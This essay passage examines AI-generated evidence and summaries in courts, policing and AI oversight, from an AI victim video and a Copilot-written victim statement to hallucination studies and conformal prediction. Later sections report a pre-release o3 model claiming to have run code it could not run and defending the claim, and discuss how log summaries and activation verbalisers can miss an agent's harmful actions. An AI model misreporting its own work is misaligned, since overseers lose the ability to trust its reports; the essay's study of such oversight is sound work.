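An appeal court in Arizona has since ruled on a more extreme kind of generated evidence. Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey dead in a road-rage confrontation in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At sentencing, Pelkey's sister played a video in which an AI likeness of him addressed the court. The speech began with a disclosure that the likeness was a "version" of Pelkey recreated through AI, and later included a message to Horcasitas professing a belief in forgiveness.

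The judge imposed ten and a half years. On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reports that the court found the video unreliable and ordered a new sentencing. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the trial judge had relied on the video, and no earlier Arizona case had dealt with an AI depiction of a victim offered in this way.

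The video carried a label, so nobody in the courtroom could have taken it for a recording, but the ruling suggests that a label is not always enough. The judge could learn from it that software had produced the likeness, but not whether Pelkey would have said those words. The speech also described the likeness as "a true representation" of who he was, and the video included real footage of him, both of which weakened the label's effect. An enhanced film can at least be compared with its blurred original, but Pelkey never gave this speech, so there was no original to compare. His sister could have told the court in her own voice what she thought he would have said.

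### A statement written to raise a sentence

In *R v Gibson*, decided on 22 September 2026, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered a victim personal statement, a document in which a victim describes how a crime affected them. Jerome Gibson had pleaded guilty to wounding or inflicting serious injury, threatening someone with a blade and damaging property, and received 44 months in prison. The prosecution had used the statement, but it turned out that a police officer had generated it by uploading the transcript of the victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

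*AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) quotes the officer's instructions. The officer asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible", one that would make a judge "weep when reading". The officer also quoted the sentencing guideline and wanted the text to meet its higher category of harm, with the stated goal of getting the highest sentence.

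Gibson argued that the statement had made his sentence unfair, but the appeal judges rejected this argument. The sentencing judge had recognised the document as rhetoric and relied on only two facts in it, that the attacker wore a balaclava and that the victim feared he meant to kill her. The victim had said both in the interview, so the appeal judges were satisfied that Copilot had not made them up and that the statement had not increased the sentence. They still called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and said that the police must never write witness statements like this, and that nobody should rely on one in a criminal case. The officer has been off frontline duties and under investigation over this and other cases.

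Unlike the plate with the missing character, this case did not require Copilot to fill a gap, because the interview transcript was available. It wrote a tear-jerker because the officer asked for one. A model that never stated an unsupported fact could have followed the same instruction through emphasis and wording.

Checking each fact against the transcript would therefore not have been enough. A victim's own description is evidence of harm partly because someone who had suffered less would probably have described it differently. A program told to reach the higher category will write in much the same tone whether the harm was severe or moderate, so its tone has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for severe versus moderate harm, even if every event in the statement happened.

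English law doesn't require witnesses to write their own statements. Dolan and Hill, who are barristers, say that police officers often draft them and that lawyers may suggest further matters to cover. The content must still be the witness's own uninfluenced account, limited to facts, and the witness must read it or hear it read, then sign it as true. Dolan and Hill conclude that the court was objecting to the corruption of the evidence, and that AI was only the means. They mention a 2013 case, long before chatbots could draft statements, in which a judge criticised a witness statement full of argument. Their reading is plausible, because an officer could have done the same harm by dramatising the statement by hand.

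A harder problem arises when a witness uses AI before giving evidence, as in *Rex v F.G.D* (2026). The trial judge thought a fair trial had become impossible and halted the case. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision and ordered a retrial because, on the facts, the trial process could deal with any unfairness. But as Slaughter and May's *AI as witness coach* explains, the court also held that the ban on coaching witnesses about the substance of their evidence covers coaching by AI, and it wanted witnesses "firmly discouraged" from preparing with AI at all.

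In Gibson the transcript survived, so the judges could compare the statement with what the victim had said. There is no such record of what a witness originally remembered. If a chatbot suggests a detail and the witness comes to remember it, the witness will repeat it sincerely, and cross-examination may not reveal where it came from.

### Derbyshire, and what British police may use

In June 2026 Derbyshire Constabulary, an English police force, announced a criminal investigation into an officer alleged to have perverted the course of justice by using AI to create evidential material in several cases. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reported that the officer was off frontline duties and that no one had been arrested. It also reported that the force had not said what the material was, so the public can't tell whether the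 officer allegedly invented facts, reworded real ones or did something else. The Crown Prosecution Service was contacting defence lawyers and courts about the cases that might be affected, according to FeedBagel's *Derbyshire police officer investigated for allegedly using AI to fabricate evidence*.

A second inquiry in the same force, made public in October, concerns a senior detective. 0dev's *Senior UK Police Detective Investigated for Using AI to Maintain Case Records* reports that this is a different officer. The Independent Office for Police Conduct is examining allegations that the detective used Copilot to formulate policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions in criminal investigations. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reports that the detective has received notice of possible gross misconduct and that there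 is no finding yet. If the allegations are true, the detective's records could mislead even where their facts are correct. A decision log is meant to show why an officer acted, and a justification that a program composed afterwards would look the same whether or not the officer had that reason at the time.

Derbyshire police had approved Copilot in May 2025 for drafting reports and summarising information, provided officers did not enter sensitive or personal data. This condition protects privacy but does not prevent invented or slanted content. National guidance went further in June 2026, days before the first Derbyshire case became public. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *因用AI编造证据材料，英国一警员面临刑事调查* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that the new national police AI centre told officers not to draft court statements with generative AI, in case false content got into them. The centre's head,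 Alex Murray, said some forces had to wait because the necessary checks were not complete.

The chief constable of West Midlands Police recently retired after his force used false information from Copilot in its case for banning visiting football fans from a match.

Undisclosed use is turning up elsewhere in the courts. *Поліцейський з Англії попросив ШІ написати показання так, щоб суддя заплакав* (2026), in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. Many involved invented precedents or laws, and in November a Crown Prosecution Service lawyer cited a precedent that did not exist. The count comes from published judgments, so it includes only cases where somebody noticed. A sentence that a witness never said is much harder to find than a false citation, which anyone can look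 up, so the true number of AI-written statements could be far higher.

### Reports written from body-camera audio

Some US police departments routinely use software to draft reports. Axon, which makes body cameras, sells one such program, called Draft One. It transcribes the camera's audio, and a language model then drafts a report from the transcript for the officer to check, complete and approve.

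The audio does not capture a suspect's nod or a knife lying on a table. The model can leave such details out, mark a gap or guess. Draft One inserts bracketed placeholders for the officer to fill in, which is a sensible form of abstention, but it can only mark gaps it has detected. If a transcript reads "put it down" and the officer's next words are "thank you", a fluent account would describe the suspect putting down a weapon, even if the object was a phone.

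AI-written reports can also misuse sound that is really on the recording. In 2026 an AI-written police report in Utah described an officer turning into a frog. According to TechSpot, the software had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. The program had attached real words from the audio to the wrong event rather than inventing them, so a check of the report against the transcript might have found support for the claim. A person caught the mistake before anyone submitted the report, which was easy because the event was impossible. If the television had been showing a crime drama, the report might have included a threat or a confession, and the officer would have had to remember that nobody in the room had said it.

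The transcript itself may contain inventions. Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition program, in 2023 and found that about 1% of its transcripts of short clips contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. These were more common when the speaker paused for longer. Whisper is trained to turn sound into fluent text, and it sometimes produced text even during a pause, when it had little sound to work from. A low error rate per clip can still make an error likely somewhere in a long recording. If an hour's interview consisted of 120 clips, each with an independent 1% chance of an invented passage, the chance of at least one would be 70%. Speech recognition has improved since 2023, so this is not an estimate for current systems.

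Researchers evaluating report-writing tools have studied speed more than accuracy. Ian Adams and colleagues ran a randomised trial with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, and found that officers did not finish their reports any faster with AI. This result does not show whether the reports were accurate. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to compare each claim in a report with both the video and the audio, and separate what the program added from what the officer added.

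That separation requires the first draft, which Axon originally designed Draft One not to keep. California now requires departments to disclose AI use in a report and to keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report. Utah requires disclosure and makes the officer certify that they have checked the report. Keeping the draft is the more useful requirement, because it lets a defence lawyer see whether the officer wrote a disputed sentence or merely left it in. The officer's signature alone doesn't show that. An officer who reads a convincing draft soon after an incident may also come to remember events as the draft describes them, as a coached witness might.

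### Rules, and the case for admission

In August 2025, a US judicial committee published for comment a proposed Federal Rule of Evidence, Rule 707, which is not in force. It would apply to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. The output would have to meet the same reliability standard as expert testimony, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The rule would close a gap, because a party can otherwise avoid questions about a method by showing the output and calling no expert. It would not have changed much in Puloka, where both sides had experts and the court applied state rules.

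In England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. This presumption is poorly suited to generative software, which can work as intended and still produce false detail, as when it turns an ambiguous smear into a clear but wrong 8. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project that answered a government call for evidence, proposes a separate category for evidence that is the direct output of software, as opposed to a digital recording of something people did. It includes AI-written witness statements and crime reports in this category. The distinction is useful, but enhanced footage falls between the two because some of its detail comes from the camera and some from the program.

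The European Union's AI Act instead regulates the systems. It classes AI that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence as high-risk, so such systems must be tested and documented. An image enhancer may fall outside that class because it does not obviously evaluate evidence. Makers of generative systems must also mark their output as artificial in a machine-readable form, unless the system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the input. A seller of enhancement software might rely on that exception, but a defence lawyer could argue that changing a 3 into a J is a substantial alteration. National law still mostly determines whether a court may admit the picture.

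Some critics want courts to go further and exclude systems that nobody can inspect. Criminal Legal News cites Brandon Garrett and Cynthia Rudin, who argue that only inspectable, "glass box" systems are acceptable when someone's liberty is at stake. A US Department of Justice report from December 2024 makes the weaker recommendation that developers of forensic AI document their training data and test for demographic bias.

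The glass-box demand may be too strict. Courts accept fingerprint examiners, whose reasoning nobody can inspect directly. The best evidence of their reliability comes from tests on prints whose source the researchers know. Similar tests could give courts reason to trust a plate-reading network. A blanket ban would exclude readings even from networks that identify characters far better than people do, such as the one Lorch and colleagues built. Such a ban could hurt a defendant whose best evidence is an unreadable plate on somebody else's car.

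The case for exclusion is strongest when the tool produces a picture. The jury can already see the original, and the enhanced version adds no information about the scene. It may help people notice details in the original, but they can't tell those details from ones the program added. An expert can provide most of the same benefit without that risk by reporting a reading of the image and the error rate for such readings on test images of equally poor quality. It would have been fair to require this of Puloka's lawyers, though it might have been impossible with ten seconds of blurred film.

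## Summaries and reports used for decisions and for overseeing AI

A program that summarises a document receives the whole document as input, so any unsupported statement in its summary is an avoidable error. Researchers can count these errors by comparing the summary with the document.

### Copying and rewording

Early neural summarisers often made these errors, mostly when they reworded the article instead of copying from it. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) studied five of them on two collections of news articles. In the first collection, the programs learned from bullet-point summaries that reuse much of the article's wording. In the second, they learned from one-sentence BBC introductions written in mostly new words. People judged whether the programs' sentences were faithful to the article, leaving out any that were copied from it. For the best program, 95% of the verdicts were "faithful"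 on the first collection and 61% on the second. The judges also agreed with each other less often on the second, so the errors there seem to have been harder to spot as well as more common.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of rewording, because the two collections also differ in how well the articles support the summaries. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) left the second collection out of *Faithful or Extractive?* because earlier work had found that almost 77% of its human-written summaries contained material that was not in the article. A program that imitates those summaries well will add unsupported material too. Realism leads to invented detail here, as it does with images, but only because of the examples the developers chose.

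Other teams had announced more faithful summarisers, but Ladhak and colleagues suspected that these mostly copied more of the source text. To check, they sorted headlines by how much each copied from the first sentence of its article, split them into quarters, and trained the same model separately on each quarter.

| Training headlines | Words copied from the article | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
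| Most reworded quarter | 50% | 72% |
| Second quarter | 61% | 80% |
| Third quarter | 74% | 87% |
| Most copied quarter | 87% | 89% |

Joining these points gives a curve that shows how faithful headlines can be through copying alone. One of the announced methods raised faithfulness from 83.3% to 87.2%, but copying could account for that gain, since the method copied 80% of its words and the curve is at about 87.8% at that level. The researchers' own system wrote one headline with each of the four models and chose the most reworded one that an automatic checker accepted. It reached 84.2% with 65% of words copied, which is more than the roughly 81.7% that copying alone would give.

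The curve resembles the trade-off between realism and accuracy in images, but it describes one generation of programs, not a limit on what programs can do. When the researchers used human verdicts to choose among the four headlines, faithfulness rose to 98% with only 64% of words copied. The 98% is inflated because they used the same verdicts to choose the headlines and to score them. It still suggests that the four nearly always included a faithful, reworded headline, and that the difficulty was recognising it.

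### How often current models invent

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 models whose parameters are public. Roig filled a database with made-up facts, turned it into documents with fixed templates, and gave each model the documents and a list of questions. Some questions were traps that asked about things the documents never mention, or about a detail that a particular document leaves out. The right response to these was to say that the information was not there.

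With 32,000 tokens of documents (roughly 24,000 words), the best model invented answers to 1.19% of the trap questions and the median model to about 25%. The lowest rate rose to 3.19% at 128,000 tokens and 10.25% at 200,000, partly because five of the seven best models at 32,000 tokens were not tested at 200,000. Among models tested at all three lengths, the effect of length varied widely. Qwen3 Next's rate rose from 7% to 10%, and GLM 4.6's from 7% to 70%.

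A model could be good at finding facts and still invent them often. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about nine in ten questions correctly when the answer was in a single document. On the trap questions, GLM 4.5 Air invented answers 3% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 50%. Always picking the most probable next token did not reliably reduce invention either. In just over half of the combinations of model, document length and hardware, a setting with some randomness led to less invention.

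These rates apply only to trap questions. If one question in fifty asks about something absent, the median model would invent answers to about 0.5% of all questions for this reason. Roig, who works for Kamiwaza AI, concludes that models hallucinate "substantially, and unavoidably" in this kind of work. The experiment supports "substantially" for most of the models tested, but it cannot support "unavoidably", because a test of 35 existing models does not show what a better one could do. The best of them found 98% of the facts that were present and rarely invented absent ones.

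Reports that a model writes after its own research are a harder case, because the model also chooses what to look at. In *Hunt Instead of Wait*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models a large database and the name of one patient, company or fitness-tracker wearer, but no question to answer. Each model ran queries, noted after each step what it had learned, decided when to stop, and wrote a final report. The team checked 1,850 of the findings against everything the model had seen. The share containing a true statement that the model could not have derived from the data ranged from 0.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 5.7% for Qwen3 Next, with GPT-5.2 at 1.0% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 4.1%. With an average of about 60 findings for each model and database, one extra case changes a figure by more than a percentage point, so the sample is too small to rank the models.

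In the medical examples, such statements arose when some models retrieved only the first few rows of a patient's medication list, then added other drugs that doctors commonly prescribe for the same diagnosis. The additions were correct, so a test that compared the report with the truth would have passed them. But they were guesses, and the next patient might not be taking the usual drugs. This count leaves out false statements. In a separate review of failures, the team found that stronger models often made assumptions that the data did not fully support, and that some models mistook a falling trend for a rising one.

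*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with human summarisers on material ranging from Chinese fiction to European Union law. Without knowing which summaries people had written, readers rated the human ones higher for faithfulness and for how much they conveyed, while GPT-5.4 and Claude wrote more coherently. The differences were modest, at most about half a point on a five-point scale.

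The researchers also had programs break each summary into single claims and look for support for each one. When only the original document counted as evidence, human summaries had a higher share of supported claims than the average model's on four of the five collections, by about 6 percentage points on each. On the fifth, which consists of news summaries of scientific papers, 69% of the human claims and 74% of the models' claims had support. The order there depends on what counts as evidence, because science writers explain a finding by adding background that the paper leaves out because its intended readers already know it, and a check against the paper alone marks that background as unsupported. When the programs could also search the web, the human score rose to about the level of the other collections.

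The right check depends on what readers take the summary to be. Readers of a news story about a protein don't assume that the paper explained what proteins do. But readers of a witness interview summary attribute every statement to the witness, so even correct background is invented detail unless the summary marks it as an addition.

Different definitions of error also explain why published "hallucination rates" can differ more than tenfold. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies gaps in knowledge, false beliefs, bad reasoning and broken instructions as hallucinations, so even an answer that exceeds a length limit is included.

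| Test | What counts as an error | Lowest rate for any AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about absent facts, 32,000 tokens | Any specific answer | 1.2% of these questions |
| Reports on a database | True statements that the model could not have derived | 0.6% of findings |
| Summaries of EU legal texts | Claims for which programs found no support in the text | 20% of claims |
| PRISM | Failures of knowledge, reasoning or instruction-following | 13.9%, averaged over the four kinds |

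The 20% figure for legal texts almost certainly overstates how often the best model invents claims. By the same measure, 15% of the claims in the human summaries were unsupported, and the checking programs must have missed the support for some of them. The 5-point gap between the best model and the human summaries is more informative than either number. All of these models are older than the strongest ones on sale in late 2026, so current rates may well be lower.

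### What a faithful summary can leave out

Suppose an analyst reports that a licence plate ends in an 8 or a B, and that 8 is somewhat more likely. A summary could faithfully shorten this to "the analyst thought an 8 was more likely than a B", or even "the analyst favoured an 8". But "the plate ends in an 8" is unfaithful, because leaving out the uncertainty creates a claim the analyst didn't make. Omissions can also do harm when every remaining sentence is true, as when a summary of a medical file leaves out an allergy.

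The database experiment measures how much gets lost. Liu, Yu and colleagues listed 2,058 facts that a good analyst could discover, and a program marked which of them a model's writing supported. For company accounts, they scored both the notes each model made along the way and its final report.

| Model | Facts supported by the step-by-step notes | Facts supported by the final report |
|---|---|---|
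| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 61% |
| GLM-4.6 | 60% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 41% |
| GPT-5.1 | 37% | 44% |

Most models lost facts between the notes and the report, and some lost more than a third. A report has to be shorter than the notes, so not every loss is a mistake, and the checklist may not match what a particular reader wants to know. GPT-5.1's results show that the loss is not inevitable, because reviewing everything at the end can reveal connections that no single step did. On the hospital records and the fitness data, the scores for the notes and the report were mostly close. But a reader who had only the final report on a company could not tell whether it had left out much of what was in the notes.

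Longer documents make the problem worse. On the science papers, AI judges rated the human summaries 0.18 points more informative than the models' when the paper was in the shortest third, and 0.54 points more when it was in the longest third. The human summaries were shorter on average relative to the original, so greater length does not explain their higher ratings. The models followed the document's order more closely, while the human writers reorganised it. This is consistent with the human writers having thought harder about what mattered, although sentence order alone cannot prove it.

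To check a summary for invented details, a reader looks for the basis of each sentence in the document, which is quick if the summary is short. This check does not reveal omissions. To find those, someone has to go through the document and judge whether each point should have been included, which takes about as long as working without a summary. It also requires a view on what matters, which depends on the decision the summary is for.

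### A football match that never took place

In October 2025 a safety advisory group convened by the city council in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa on 6 November, on the recommendation of West Midlands Police. The police later gave the group a written report stating that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary for England and Wales, found in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) that no such match had taken place. One of the people he interviewed told him that the statement came from a search with Microsoft Copilot and was "an AI hallucination".

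The invented match could not have caused the ban, although press accounts can give that impression. The group decided on the ban on 16 October, and the match appeared in a paper prepared for its meeting on 24 October. The paper still mattered because ministers had objected to the ban and the group's chair had promised to use the paper for a completely fresh consideration. The ban stayed in place.

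Other AI material did reach the group before the decision. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports that a police letter of 10 October contained questionable claims about disorder at the club's 2024 match in Amsterdam, and that some of these claims came from an AI search. Cooke says that the spoken briefing on 16 October did not repeat the letter's errors, though the commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended the ban. AI-generated claims may therefore have contributed to the decision, but the official findings do not show that it would have been different without them.

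Both inquiries put most of the blame on people. Cooke found confirmation bias within the force. He listed eight inaccuracies in the paper, and at least some had nothing to do with software. The paper said that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, for example, when the Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200. The chief constable later called the larger figure a "professional assumption". The paper also said that Maccabi supporters had thrown members of the public into the river, but according to the Dutch police, the person thrown in was a Maccabi supporter.

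The most serious distortion may have been an omission. The police had intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match, but the committee found that the force's presentations to the advisory group concentrated on the danger from the visiting supporters. Checking every sentence of the paper against a reliable source would have exposed the invented match within minutes, but not the omission.

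The evidence was also harder to check than it should have been. Much of the case rested on a video call with the Dutch police that nobody recorded, and the officer who took handwritten notes threw them away after turning them into an email. When the two forces disagreed about the call, that email was the best remaining record. The chief constable told the committee in December that the West Ham match had come from scraping social media, and in January that it had come from a Google search and that his force did not use AI. He corrected the January account six days later. The committee accepted that he had not known, because nobody had told him about the unauthorised use of Copilot.

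In January 2026 the home secretary declared that she had no confidence in the police chief, the first such declaration about a police leader in two decades, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026). By August the police watchdog, the IOPC, was investigating the conduct of the chief, three other officers and a member of staff.

### Summaries of what an AI agent did

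Companies increasingly let AI *agents* work through long tasks by themselves, searching files, running programs and acting on the results. An agent's log can record every command and its result. This gives someone overseeing the agent an unusually good record, since it need not depend on anyone's memory or on what the agent says about itself. But a log of 200,000 tokens would take a person about ten hours to read, so the overseer may ask a language model for a summary.

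Of these studies, the database experiment comes closest to testing such summaries, because in each final report the model reviewed its own complete log. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that some reports, especially from smaller models, left out key points that the model had discovered earlier. But the checklist covered facts about companies and patients, not the agent's conduct, so the experiment does not show how often a summary would fail to mention that the agent had deleted a file or looked at data it did not need.

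An average score would be a poor measure of that anyway, as it was of small errors in brain scans. If one command among 2,000 did damage, a summary that covered the other 1,999 perfectly would score almost 100%. Reading random extracts from the log does not help much either, because an overseer who reads 100 of the 2,000 commands has a 5% chance of seeing the harmful one. Ordinary software is a better choice for questions that can be specified in advance. For example, a program that searches the log for commands that delete files will not fabricate any, and will miss only those in a form its programmer did not foresee.

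On long tasks, some AI agents also replace the early part of their log with notes they write for themselves. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 Next. With notes, the share of checklist facts that its final reports supported fell from 31% to 25% on company accounts and from 21% to 14% on hospital records, but rose from 33% to 36% on fitness data. The model also tended to read more data at once and finish its research earlier, so lost information probably doesn't fully explain these changes. An overseer who sees only the notes could not tell what information the model had found and then left out.

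### Models' accounts of their own work

A user can ask a model what it did instead of reading a log. The research lab Transluce reported in April 2025 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have run computer code when it had no tool for doing so. When users questioned this, the model defended the claim with further details. In one case, it said it had run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT. Programmers often write such sentences, so the claims looked normal.

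When a model says "I ran the code and it worked," a reader can check the log for the command, but someone who sees only the conversation has nothing to compare the claim with. If the model would say the same thing whether or not it had run the code, the claim's likelihood ratio for that person is close to 1.

OpenAI has tried to train models to be more candid about themselves. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version of a method in which a model reports when it has broken instructions or taken a shortcut that its developers did not intend. The newsletter article *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives results for a version of GPT-5 on five tests of hallucination:

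| | Model confessed | Model did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| It had hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| It had not hallucinated | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The four figures add up to 95.3%, so a few cases are missing from this table. Among the cases it includes, the model confessed to 93% of its hallucinations and falsely confessed in 21% of the cases without one. A confession therefore favours a real hallucination by a likelihood ratio of about 4.5, and the absence of a confession favours a clean answer by a ratio of about 11. Either result is far more informative than a standard reply that the model is confident.

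However, the tests provoked hallucinations in more than two-fifths of cases, which made confessions look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. If only 1% of answers contained a hallucination and the model confessed at the same rates, about one confession in 23 would point to a real one, and users might soon learn to ignore them. False confessions might be rarer on easier questions, but we can't tell from these figures. The newsletter also cites a more basic limit from the study, that a model will not confess to an error it has not detected. If it has misread a table, its account of its work will contain the same misreading.

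It is harder to check why a model did something than what it did. A log can show that an agent rejected a job applicant, and it may include a written explanation, but the same model generated that explanation. Turpin and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues, found that step-by-step explanations can look plausible without reflecting the information the model relied on. Researchers can test whether a stated reason was the real one by changing the relevant input and seeing whether the decision changes. If the stated reason for a rejection is lack of experience, they can add five years of experience to the application and run the model again.

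### Putting a model's internal activations into words

Some researchers examine a model's internal workings instead of relying on its own account. As a model processes a text, it computes lists of several thousand numbers, called *activations*, that encode what it has worked out so far. The researchers pass these to a second language model, a *verbaliser*, which describes them in ordinary language or answers questions about them. The activations are a complete and exact record, but nobody can read them directly. This means a person cannot check a statement such as "the model suspects that the customer is lying" against the activations in the way that they could check a summary against a document.

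A verbaliser, which describes another model's activations in words, is itself a language model trained on text about all kinds of situations, so it can produce a plausible description without using the activations. If the other model has just processed "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the verbaliser reports the thought "Paris", it may have got that from the activations or just completed the sentence.

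*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests for this by withholding the activations and giving the verbaliser only the text that the first model read. If a task requires private information about the first model, the verbaliser should then do worse. On some tasks researchers commonly use to evaluate these methods, the descriptions did not seem to provide anything beyond what the verbaliser could get from the text. Good scores on those tasks are therefore no evidence that a method can read a model's internal state.

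This result covers only some tasks and particular methods, so verbalisers may sometimes use the activations. But it does mean that an overseer can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose an agent has read an angry email, and the verbaliser reports that the agent is thinking about conflict. If the verbaliser would give the same report for any model that had read the email, the report adds nothing to the email. It is informative only if it would have been different for a model that reacted differently to the same text.

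Researchers can test that directly by training two copies of a model to differ in a known way, for example by teaching one of them a false fact. They then give both copies the same text, which does not mention the fact, and pass each set of activations to the verbaliser without saying which copy it came from. If the descriptions do not differ, the verbaliser is giving descriptions it would give for any model. If they differ in a way that matches the known difference, the researchers can count how often this happens and calculate a likelihood ratio for that kind of description.

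## Ways to show doubt instead of one realistic answer

A designer who wants an enhanced picture of the plate to show "8 or B" must give up either some realism or the convenience of a single answer.

### Blurrier pictures and adjustable ones

The simplest option is to print the average estimate, which has the least squared error but isn't realistic. On the doubtful plate, the average overlays an 8 and a B, so the viewer can see both candidates. This works only when the alternatives are about equally likely, because unlikely ones are too faint to see. In *From Posterior Sampling to Meaningful Diversity in Image Restoration*, Cohen, Bahat and colleagues (2023) hid the eyes in a face photograph and had a diffusion model fill them in 100 times. Only about two of the faces wore glasses, so an average of all 100 would show the glasses at about 2% strength, which nobody would notice.

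Adjustable programs have a setting for how much realism to accept. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) built one for enlarging pictures in *One-Step Flow for Image Super-Resolution with Tunable Fidelity-Realism Trade-offs*. They point out that medical imaging, remote sensing and film upscaling need different levels. A hospital or police laboratory could fix such a setting at the accurate end as a safeguard.

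Intermediate settings are riskier than they sound. At the halfway setting, the plate shows an 8 at 80% strength over a B at 20%. A hurried viewer will probably read it as an 8, although the odds are still only 60 to 40 in favor of an 8. An operator who can change the setting can also keep adjusting it until the picture looks convincing.

### Several possible pictures

A system can instead show several posterior samples side by side. Each picture is realistic, and the differences between them show which details the record doesn't determine. Programs with no random input can't do this directly, but Ohayon and colleagues (2024) showed that tiny changes to the input can make them produce different plausible outputs. However, these outputs aren't guaranteed to appear with the right frequencies.

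A handful of samples can easily miss an alternative. Five samples of the doubtful character all show the same reading about 9% of the time. A detail that appears in 2% of samples, like the glasses, is missing from a set of five 90% of the time. *Hierarchical Uncertainty Exploration via Feedforward Posterior Trees* (2024) warns that users may have to go through hundreds of samples to confirm or rule out a suspicion.

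Cohen, Bahat and colleagues therefore chose five pictures out of 100 that differed as much as possible. Their method starts with a random picture and keeps adding the one least like those already chosen. In a study with face photographs, people found these sets more diverse than random ones, as expected from a method that selects for diversity. But the sets don't show how likely each feature is. If one of the five faces wears glasses, people may put the chance of glasses at 20% when it is 2%.

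The posterior-tree method avoids this by sorting the possibilities into branches and giving the likelihood of each. The plate would have two branches, an 8 at 60% and a B at 40%. Pictures of these add little to a written sentence with the same numbers, but they could be much more useful for a face or a scan, where the alternatives are hard to describe.

### Marking the doubtful regions

Samples can also be combined to show which parts of an image need caution. *High Volume Rate 3D Ultrasound Reconstruction with Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes two displays. One is a heat map that colours each pixel by how much the samples vary there. The other is a composite that takes each pixel from a randomly chosen sample, so it loses realism only where the samples disagree. On the plate, the strokes that an 8 and a B share would look solid in the composite, and the places where they differ would look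 speckled.

Both displays show how much the samples differ from each other, which is only an indirect measure of error. *Trustworthy MRI Reconstruction via Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification with Sparsity Prior Models* (2026) reports that, on scans made from part of the data, the uncertainty maps correlated well with maps of the actual errors. But even when the correlation is good over a whole picture, the map can miss a mistake in one corner, and a network that fills in the same wrong face every time would produce an almost blank map. Users need to know how often the displays miss errors.

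### Conformal prediction, step by step

*Conformal prediction* is a way to get such a rate from any model, even a badly calibrated one. Instead of one answer it gives a set of answers, which contains the true one at least as often as the user asks, say 90% of the time. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, explain the most common version. Applied to a program that reads the doubtful character, it works like this:

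1. Collect a *calibration set* of cases with known answers that played no part in training the program. Here it contains 999 smears from plates that somebody has read up close.
2. Give each case a *score* for how badly the program's prediction fitted the truth. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the true character. That is 0.4 for the roughly 599 smears that lean the right way, and 0.6 for the other 400.
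3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position $k$ as the *threshold*, where $n$ is the number of cases, α is the share of misses the user will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up:

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

4. For a new smear, score every possible character as if it were the true one, and keep those at or below the threshold.

With α at 10%, k is 900, so the threshold is the 900th score, 0.6. If a new smear looks more like an 8 than a B, the 8 scores 0.4 and the B scores 0.6, so both stay in the set. A K has a probability near zero, so it scores almost 1 and drops out. The correct output at 90% is therefore "8 or B". If the user had asked for only 55%, the threshold would be 0.4 and the set would contain only the 8.

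If C(Y) is the set that the program gives for record Y, the guarantee (called *coverage*) is

$$P\big(X \in C(Y)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The proof assumes only that the new case is *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, meaning that their order carries no information. The score of the new smear's true character is then equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so it is among the lowest 900 at least 90% of the time.

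The set doesn't show which member is more likely, which Hullman and colleagues consider a weakness for making decisions. An officer deciding which of two cars to visit first needs the probabilities, 60 and 40 percent, as well as the two possible letters.

### Where the guarantee stops

Coverage is an average over all cases, so it can be much lower for one group of them. Suppose that 85% of a camera's pictures are clear enough to read with 99% accuracy, the other 15% are smears like ours, and the program's probabilities match those odds. In a calibration set of 999 such pictures, about 841 have a score of 0.01 and about 90 have a score of 0.4, so the 900th score is 0.4. For a smear that is most likely an 8, the set then contains only the 8. The guarantee still holds because the sets contain the right character about 93% of the time overall, but for smears they do so only 60% of the time.

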